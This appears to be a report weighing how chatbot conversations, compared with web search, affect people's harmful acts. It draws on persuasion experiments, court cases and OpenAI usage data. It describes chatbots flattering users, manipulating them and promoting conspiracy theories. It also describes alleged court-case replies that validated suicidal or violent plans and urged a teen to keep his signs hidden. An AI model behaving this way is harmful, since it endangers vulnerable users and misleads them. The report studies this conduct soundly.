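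Fitting advice to someone's question could help more than using stored data about them. Arguments that addressed people's own reasons worked well in the conspiracy experiments, but those experiments measured beliefs, not actions. Argyle and colleagues found little advantage for customised messages. Few studies have tested whether advice that fits someone's question makes them more likely to act on it.

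Switching off a chatbot's memory to make it safer would remove the stored data, which seems to have a small effect, but leave the chatbot just as able to respond to everything the user says in the current conversation. A search engine can also respond to some details, since a person can type "insomnia after night shifts" and find a page on that problem. But it can't ask which shifts the person works or whether they have tried blackout curtains.

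Stored data may have a larger effect in everyday use than in these trials. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that their four-point estimate could be a lower bound, because real assistants may remember dozens or even hundreds of conversations. A longer memory should help a chatbot give advice that suits someone's circumstances, but it also gives the chatbot more old or mistaken information to act on, such as a reference to a partner who has since left.

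## Experiments on harmful advice and harmful intentions

In the trial of personal advice, a safety filter replaced any reply that looked harmful. Researchers take such precautions because they can't ethically encourage randomly chosen people to hurt themselves or others. Akbulut and colleagues make the same point about their studies of manipulation, which therefore put only small sums at stake. Other researchers have studied cheating in a game, reluctance to apologise, or belief in a conspiracy theory. These are mild substitutes for serious harm, and each leaves out some of what normally holds people back from it, such as fear of punishment or the sight of a victim.

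### Advice to cheat

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether advice could make people lie for money. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. Each point was worth 50 pence, up to £3 for a six, and one in ten participants received the payment. Nobody could check an individual roll, but honest reports should average 3.5, so a higher group average reveals lying.

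Before rolling, most of the 1,817 participants read a short text that encouraged them either to be honest or to overstate their roll. Other people had written half of the texts, and GPT-J, a small early language model, had written the rest after training on human-written examples. One group read no advice. The table covers that group and the participants who didn't know whether a person or an AI had written their advice.

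| Advice | Average reported roll | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, written by AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest, written by a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Cheat, written by AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Cheat, written by a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

The AI's advice to cheat raised the average overstatement from 0.48 to 1.09. Advice to be honest made no significant difference, whoever wrote it. Telling people that an AI had written the advice to cheat didn't weaken its effect.

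Participants already knew how to report a false number, so the advice must have made them more willing to do it, perhaps by giving them an excuse. The advice was a fixed text, which means encouragement can work without any back-and-forth. The comparison with search therefore depends partly on whether chatbots encourage people more often than the pages they would otherwise have read.

Participants in this experiment overstated their rolls even without advice, so the result is evidence about small, private wrongs that people are already tempted to commit. It probably extends to padding an expenses claim. It is much weaker evidence about violence or self-harm, where people have far stronger reasons to hold back.

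### Live advice about a selfish choice

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a real lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Before choosing, some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Neither kind of adviser had instructions to favour a particular amount.

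ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of chats, compared with 47% for human advisers. Participants also found ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Yet they gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The confidence interval for ChatGPT compared with no advice is about £10 less to £1 more, so a modest drop in generosity is still possible.

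When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In the chats where it suggested an amount to a user, it suggested only £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues think it accommodated the user's perspective. An adviser that mostly agrees with people may leave their behaviour unchanged, which would help explain why convincing advice had so little effect.

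### Telling people they were right

Agreement may matter more to someone who feels torn. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on disputes between people. In two, participants imagined a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds.

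Participants rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. Those who got the affirming replies scored 1.34 points (28%) and 1.04 points (21%) lower in the imagined disputes, and 0.49 points (10%) lower after the live chats. Neither a friendly tone nor a label attributing the reply to a person significantly changed this willingness.

The 10% compares an agreeable chatbot with a critical one, so it doesn't measure the effect of flattery alone. According to a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), also titled *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers told one chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite of all three. The experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chat, so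 the critical chatbot may have made people more willing to apologise while the agreeable one changed little. However, the agreeable chatbot was the more realistic of the two, because it endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

The researchers measured people's intentions to apologise, not whether they did. Refusing to apologise also takes no effort or planning, because it only means failing to do something good. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence about letting a quarrel continue, but poor evidence about attacking the other person.

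Cheng and colleagues also gave 11 models 6,560 statements about questionable actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On average, 47% of the replies that took an explicit side endorsed the action. But a typical model took an explicit side on only about 1,400 of the statements, so it openly endorsed roughly a tenth of the actions. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

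Some of the harm could build up slowly. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect described in its title from five studies with 3,075 people, including one that followed users over time. If people withdrew from friends for this reason, they would have fewer people around to object to a bad plan.

### Recommendations without reasons

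A chatbot may not need good arguments to influence a decision. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports an experiment in which 663 British adults were given everyday dilemmas. In one, they had agreed to sell an old laptop to their uncle for $200 and then found they could get $300 online. After giving a first answer, they saw advice from a chatbot to take the selfish option. The advice came with sensible reasons, no reasons, or absurd ones, such as that laptops may feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply.

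Advice without reasons moved answers about seven points out of 100 towards the selfish option, and adding sensible reasons moved them no further. Advice with absurd reasons moved answers about seven points in the opposite direction. In an earlier experiment, Landes and colleagues made the chatbot give ridiculous answers to practice questions. People trusted it less, but its later, sensible-looking advice persuaded them just as much.

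*Justification optional* describes a similar experiment with 1,269 people. They accepted advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether or not they thought the adviser was human.

Participants were judging imaginary situations, and the chatbot's key advice was written in advance. Still, the results suggest another way a chat could differ from a search that gives the same facts. A chatbot will often recommend an option if the user asks, whereas a web page seldom tells a particular reader which one to take. That recommendation is extra content even when it adds no facts. People also seem to reject plainly ridiculous advice, but a harmful recommendation can sound sensible.

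### Promoting conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the model promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and had similar effects.

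The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate arguments. Promoting the theory then raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against it still lowered belief by 11.0. Promotion had a smaller effect partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations where it was supposed to promote it. It still increased belief on average, even though only 5.9% of its checkable claims were clearly false. It could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

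That result is directly relevant to the availability argument, because a conversation can lead someone to a false conclusion through its selection of facts, even if every fact is true and easy to find. A company therefore can't show that a conversation had no effect just by pointing out that its chatbot gave only public facts. The experiment didn't test a page with the same selection of facts, though, so a one-sided article might have had the same effect.

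The fourth experiment used four newer models. People wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the chat, and rated how likely they were to share it. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Change in share who would post in favour (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 (not significant) |
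| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions. The other three models substantially increased belief but had much less effect on what people would post, although the results for Claude and Grok narrowly missed significance. When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2.

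Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. For ethical reasons, nobody published a post, so the gap is between belief and intention. Intending to share is a good stand-in for spreading misinformation. But concern for reputation may restrain people less when they expect to act in secret.

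### Manipulative chats and fixed cards

In their manipulation studies, Akbulut and colleagues recorded choices that participants thought were real. The comparison group read one-sided information cards. The percentages below combine results from Britain, the United States and India.

| Act | Cards | Chat told not to deceive | Chat told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
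| Donating to a campaign | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Asking to see a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Investing a bonus | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
| Asking to see a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Paying for a trial of a supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

The chats did significantly better than the cards for the petition and the investment, but not for the other four acts. Instructing the model to manipulate people didn't significantly increase any of the acts, although in the policy chats it raised the share of replies with a manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. People were less likely to change their beliefs or act in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if such appeals cause reactance.

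Taking a supplement comes closest to a personal risk, and the chat had almost no advantage there. One reason may be that the health cards quoted reviews from a supposed focus group, which made them more persuasive than the cards on other subjects. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and unhelpful, which may have made it less effective.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all invented, and none of the acts was clearly harmful. The studies simulate the pressure a dishonest salesperson might apply when the loss is a few pounds, so they are better evidence about scams than about violence.

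Users may also be able to resist manipulation if they can see it happening. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), an interface flagged the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation. People's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 without the warnings. The labels in the book trial were much less effective, but the comparison is loose because that trial measured a choice rather than beliefs.

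### Conversations that hold people back

In the conspiracy experiments, after a model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants about the deception, and a second conversation corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. Belief moved by at least 40 points for 16% of the people whose chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot promoted it.

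Trials of therapy chatbots have measured distress. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 people to use Woebot, a mostly scripted chatbot, for two weeks or to receive an e-book about depression. Symptoms of depression fell more in the chatbot group (*d* = 0.44), while anxiety fell in both groups. The trial is a rare comparison between a conversation and a text, but it was small and short, and the chatbot taught exercises that the book didn't.

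Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested a chatbot built on a language model in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. After four weeks, its users' symptoms of depression had improved considerably more than those of people on a waiting list. People on the waiting list were given nothing to read, so the trial can't separate the effect of conversation from the effect of getting any help. Staff also monitored the chatbot's messages, which ordinary chatbot companies can't do for every user.

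The strongest evidence about suicidal behaviour comes from conversations with people. *A Novel Brief Therapy for Patients Who Attempt Suicide* (Gysin-Maillart et al., 2016) reports a trial of 120 patients who had recently attempted suicide. Half received three therapy sessions followed by personal letters over two years, in addition to their usual care. Five of these 60 patients (8.3%) attempted suicide again, compared with 16 of the 60 in the other group (26.7%). A later Finnish trial found no significant difference between the same programme and ordinary crisis counselling, so the particular method may matter less than skilled, continuing support. A chatbot might not have the same effect as a therapist, but the first trial measured the kind of serious act that experiments on harmful advice have to avoid.

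Ethics rules let researchers randomly assign people at risk to a conversation meant to protect them, but not to one that encourages harm, so the lack of trials in which a chatbot caused serious harm isn't evidence that chatbots can't cause it.

Dissuasion doesn't always work either. Advice to be honest didn't reduce cheating, perhaps because everyone already knew that lying was wrong. A chatbot that only repeats a rule may have as little effect. The successful conversations answered people's reasons or taught them ways to cope.

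### From petitions to harmful acts

The petition trials suggest that a chat is most effective at getting people to act when they already agree. If the same is true of harmful acts, the people most likely to act on a chatbot's answer are those already partly inclined to do so.

One reason to expect this is that someone who is tempted but uneasy may be looking for permission, and advice to cheat seems to have worked by giving it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes users who repeatedly asked a chatbot whether their choices were all right. They accepted its judgments with replies such as "I'll do it" and often agreed to the commitments it prescribed. The transcripts are evidence that some people treat a chatbot as an authority on what they should do, but they don't show whether the users kept those commitments.

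A chatbot that answers practical questions one after another could also make someone more likely to act on a harmful intention by helping them plan, even if it never argues for the act. Making a plan helped people vote and get flu shots, and nothing about how planning works requires the intention to be good.

But someone who commits a serious crime can lose their freedom, and people with a harmful impulse usually have other reasons not to act on it, including conscience and the people they care about. A chat of a few minutes that overcomes forgetfulness or mild reluctance won't necessarily overcome these reasons. The effects of such chats also tend to fade, though that helps little in a crisis that lasts one evening.

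Chatbots also refuse some requests, and may object to a plan or suggest help, whereas no campaign's chatbot tried to talk people out of signing. Search results can show a helpline number, but they can't ask the person what has happened or respond to the answer. Chatbots don't protect people consistently, though, since three of the four newer models in the conspiracy experiment usually argued for false theories when told to.

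The mobilising effect probably carries over when a chatbot endorses a harmful act or helps to plan it, because validation and planning affect intentions in general. But an increase of twenty signatures per hundred chats can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on harmful acts, such as how many more people would commit a violent one.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much can depend on what the chatbot says. If 10 people in a million would commit some act after a search, and people's inclination to do it follows a bell curve, then a conversation that pushed everyone towards the act by a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect in most of these experiments, would raise the number to about 16. An equal push away from the act would lower it to about six.

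The increase is larger than the decrease. If the chatbot encouraged a random half of its users and discouraged the other half, the total would be about 11, slightly worse than search. It would have to discourage about 60% of its users to match search.

The bell curve is least reliable at such extremes, so these numbers are only an illustration. Real chatbots also don't treat users at random. People who sound dangerous or desperate may get the most careful replies, or may have talked to the chatbot for so long that it has started to agree with them.

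## Court cases, incident records and usage data

Court records show what chatbots said to a few people who went on to hurt themselves or set out to hurt others. Conversations that end well don't lead to lawsuits, so the cases can't show how often chatbots make things worse. They are more useful for examining what a chatbot contributed and whether a search could have contributed the same.

### A plan older than the chatbot

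On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, where he had gone with a loaded crossbow to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences and got a nine-year sentence, starting in a secure hospital. Hilliard (2023), *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, is unusually good evidence because it contains findings of fact made after six days of psychiatric testimony.

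Chail joined the companion app Replika on 2 December 2021 and called his companion Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. When he joined, he had already been planning to kill the Queen for most of the year. He had applied for military and police jobs to get closer to the royal family, searched the web for information about their Christmas, and bought the weapon, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea. Hilliard found that the idea also came before Chail's mental illness.

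Some of the chatbot's messages encouraged Chail and others discouraged him. When he asked if he was mad or delusional, it said it didn't think so. Three days before his arrest, he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it told him that would be all right. But when he said he would probably die, it replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. On Christmas Eve it said it would never let him die, but also agreed that they would be united in death.

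Two psychiatrists who disagreed about Chail's diagnosis both thought the chatbot, Sarai, might have strengthened his intentions. He told one of them that joining Sarai in the afterlife was "quite a big motivating factor", in the summary of the judge, Hilliard. He also told police that he gave himself up because he remembered the chatbot saying that his purpose was to live. Chail had an obvious reason to claim a change of heart after his arrest, but Hilliard accepted this account. If it is true, the chatbot helped to end the plan as well as to sustain it.

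Chail seems to have got most of his practical information from sources other than the chatbot. Two days before his arrest, he searched on his phone for the route the Queen walked at Windsor. In his journal, he credited the chatbot with one relevant fact, that his target would be at a castle. Otherwise it mostly gave him company and approval. Replika's developer was not a party to the case, and the remarks contain no response from it.

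### Adam Raine and ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their lawyers, Edelson PC, allege in the *First Amended Complaint* that he began using ChatGPT for homework and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They also allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

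The complaint quotes messages in which ChatGPT gave factual answers about methods, offered to draft a suicide note, and validated his thinking, including by telling him he didn't owe his parents his survival. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find signs of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep them hidden. When he said he was close to his brother, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see".

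OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint used selective portions of his chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

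The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* cites a Washington Post analysis of Raine's account that found 74 warnings against suicide. The Post and OpenAI may have counted different things. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. If ChatGPT gave referrals only in response to those messages, about one in four or five of them received one. Fortune also reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Raine did. This is poor evidence that ChatGPT encouraged suicide, because a reply that gives a helpline number also mentions suicide.

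A hundred referrals may not do much if the chatbot keeps helping between them. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), OpenAI said that some safeguards might not work in longer conversations, and the complaint describes long conversations. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to blame the chatbot for his death, but they don't rule out an effect. Someone already close to acting may need only a small push, and may also benefit most from a good reply.

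The suit is now one of many. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in coordinated cases against OpenAI. There were 33 coordinated cases by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

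### Sewell Setzer and a Character.AI character

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

The New York Times published some of the messages that October. When Setzer mentioned suicide, the character told him not to talk like that and said it wouldn't let him hurt himself. In their last exchange, he said he would "come home" to it, and it asked him to. In her complaint, Garcia treats this as encouragement to die. The model may only have been continuing a love story, since the words themselves didn't show what he meant, but the reply could still have encouraged him if he took it as an invitation.

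A search could have found Setzer any information he needed, but it couldn't have played a character who loved him. The argument that the same information was available elsewhere barely applies to his case.

Character Technologies expressed its condolences and announced a pop-up that directs users to a suicide helpline. In court it argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. Court filings in January 2026 showed that the companies had agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so a jury is unlikely to decide whether the chatbot contributed to his death.

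### The missing transcripts from Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and then six people at a school, five of them students, before dying by suicide. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that staff and students brought 30 suits against OpenAI after victims' families had filed seven. The province also sued OpenAI in September.

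In June 2025, OpenAI's safety team flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations about gun violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Relying on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, the province alleges that staff recommended contacting police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. OpenAI said after the attack that it had banned the account in 2025 but had not seen the credible and imminent risk it required before telling police.

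Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the chat history. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether ChatGPT supplied facts, encouraged the attack, helped plan it or objected. So far, the case provides no evidence that a conversation made anyone more willing to kill.

The province's central claim, however, is that OpenAI missed a chance to intervene. In its suit, the province says that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI replied to a similar claim in a suit over the Florida State University shooting that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). People usually reveal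 more in a conversation than in search queries, so a chatbot company may have better chances to intervene than a search company, whatever the law requires.

### What a search could have supplied

The table covers the three cases with published messages. The entries for Chail come from a judge's account, while those for Raine and Setzer come from the parties to the lawsuits and from the press.

| Element | Chail | Raine | Setzer | Could a search supply it? |
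|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Few | Answers about methods | Little role | Mostly yes |
| Validation | Didn't think he was mad | Said he didn't owe his parents his survival | Expressed love and asked him to "come home" | Only in general terms, or through a forum |
| Planning | Approved an earlier date | Offered to draft a note and urged secrecy | Not prominent | General advice, but no reply to his own plan |
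| Discouragement | Said his purpose was to live | 74 warnings by one count | Told him not to talk of suicide | Prevention pages |
| Referral to help | None in the judge's account | Over 100, according to OpenAI | No helpline pop-up at the time | Yes |

A search could have supplied most of the facts and referrals. The validation, the help with planning and the message that Chail remembered at Windsor were all replies to one person's own thoughts. If the chatbots had an effect in these cases, it probably came from those replies.

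But search results can include persuasion as well as neutral facts. In *Suicide and the internet* (2008), Lucy Biddle and colleagues typed 12 suicide-related phrases into four search engines and examined the first ten results of each search. Nearly a fifth of the 480 results were dedicated suicide sites, and about half of those encouraged or facilitated suicide. About a quarter of all results offered prevention or support, or discouraged suicide. A person in crisis could therefore find either kind of message, depending partly on what they typed and which link they chose.

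Google now shows a box with a helpline number, such as 988 in the United States, above the results of many searches about suicide. Sebastian Scherr, Mario Haim and Florian Arendt found in *Equal access to online information?* (2019) that this box appeared considerably more often in some countries and languages than in others. They did not measure how many people called the number.

Searches also led people to conversations. In *Exposure to, and searching for, information about suicide and self-harm on the Internet* (2015), Becky Mars and colleagues asked 3,946 young adults in England about their internet use. They found that 7.5% had searched for information about suicide, and 9.1% had used the internet to discuss self-harm or suicidal feelings. Of those who had visited sites with harmful instructions, 81% had also visited sites offering help. Many people in crisis seem to look for both harmful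 instructions and help, which makes the reply they get more important.

Conversation with people online did not reliably protect against suicidal thoughts. *Where do youth learn about suicides on the Internet?* (Dunlop, More and Romer, 2011) followed 719 young Americans for a year. Those who had come across suicide stories on discussion forums had a larger increase in suicidal thoughts, while those who had seen them on social networks did not. The forums may not have caused this increase, since young people whose suicidal thoughts were already increasing may have sought them out. Still, the finding suggests that for some users the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a forum where some strangers would object to a suicide plan and others would approve.

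### A million conversations a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that came to about 1.2 million people a week. The Irish Times' *A teenager started by asking AI for help with his homework* (2025) and WKBW, an American television station, both reported OpenAI's estimate.

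This is an estimate of what people disclose. It doesn't show whether ChatGPT made them better or worse, or whether ChatGPT users are unusually suicidal. The yearly share would still be 0.15% if the same people had such conversations every week, but 52 times as high, or 7.8%, if they were different people each week. In the American government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, which is between those two figures.

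OpenAI also reported that, in its own test, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Those models are now old, and OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for judging the replies. A 9% failure rate would matter if it applied to over a million people a week, but the test used unusually hard cases.

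### Deaths expected if chatbots had no effect

With so many users, some people will talk to a chatbot shortly before they die even if it has no influence on them. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 14,000 a week. Suppose that a chatbot has a billion weekly users in a world of 8.2 billion people, that they die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, and that the chatbot has no effect at all. Then:

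expected deaths among weekly users = 727,000 × (1 billion / 8.2 billion) ≈ 89,000 a year

That is about 1,700 a week. Altman made a similar estimate of 1,500 in a 2025 interview, when ChatGPT had fewer users. The assumption of equal rates is rough, because chatbot users differ from other people in age, income and country. Even at half the world's rate, the total would be over 800 a week.

Most of these people would never have mentioned suicide to the chatbot. If one in a hundred had, about 890 families a year could find such a conversation on a relative's phone. The 33 coordinated lawsuits are therefore weak evidence that chatbots increase suicide. Lawsuit counts are also unreliable because many suits can concern the same event, as do the 38 against OpenAI over the attack in Tumbler Ridge. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight American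 states sued the company on one day in October 2026 over a range of alleged wrongs, with the same lawyers and large identical passages.

By the same arithmetic, if a chatbot raised or lowered its users' risk of suicide by 1%, about 890 more or fewer people would die each year. That is about 0.1% of suicides worldwide, which is far too small a change to see in national statistics.

The people in most danger are hard to identify from transcripts. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, a billion users would include 1.5 million a week who show signs of planning suicide. Even if everyone in the group of 1,700 had shown such signs in their last week, almost 900 people would show them for every one who died. To detect an effect on deaths, researchers would need to compare the chats of people who died with those of similar users who didn't, and the companies hold those records.

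### Who starts the conversation

All these people chose to talk to a chatbot, whereas researchers pay most participants in persuasion experiments. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, argues that such experiments overstate how much influence AI will have. He accepts that chatbots can persuade people who sit down with them, but calls this the "easy" part. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

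Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign but not revolutionary, since getting the voter into a conversation costs money whether they talk to a person or a machine.

Simon's argument is convincing for campaigns, companies and anyone else who has to find an audience. It is much weaker for people in distress, because they start the conversation themselves. Chail downloaded Replika and told it about his plan, and Raine brought his suicidal thoughts to a program he already used for geometry. Both were already inclined to act, and the petition experiments suggest that a chat has the most effect on action in such people. They may also talk for far longer than the seven or nine minutes of a typical experiment.

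People in distress start searches as well as chatbot conversations, so their initiative doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a search engine. The chatbots they use also usually have no instruction to persuade them of anything, unlike those in the petition experiments. But after the first question, someone reading a page has to decide to look for more, while a chatbot responds to what they have just disclosed and often offers to continue. This gives the chatbot more opportunities to harm or help them.

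A chatbot may also take the place of a person rather than a search. Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie confided in ChatGPT before she died by suicide. Reiley told WKBW that she can't know whether her daughter would have been more inclined to confide in a person if the chatbot hadn't been there.
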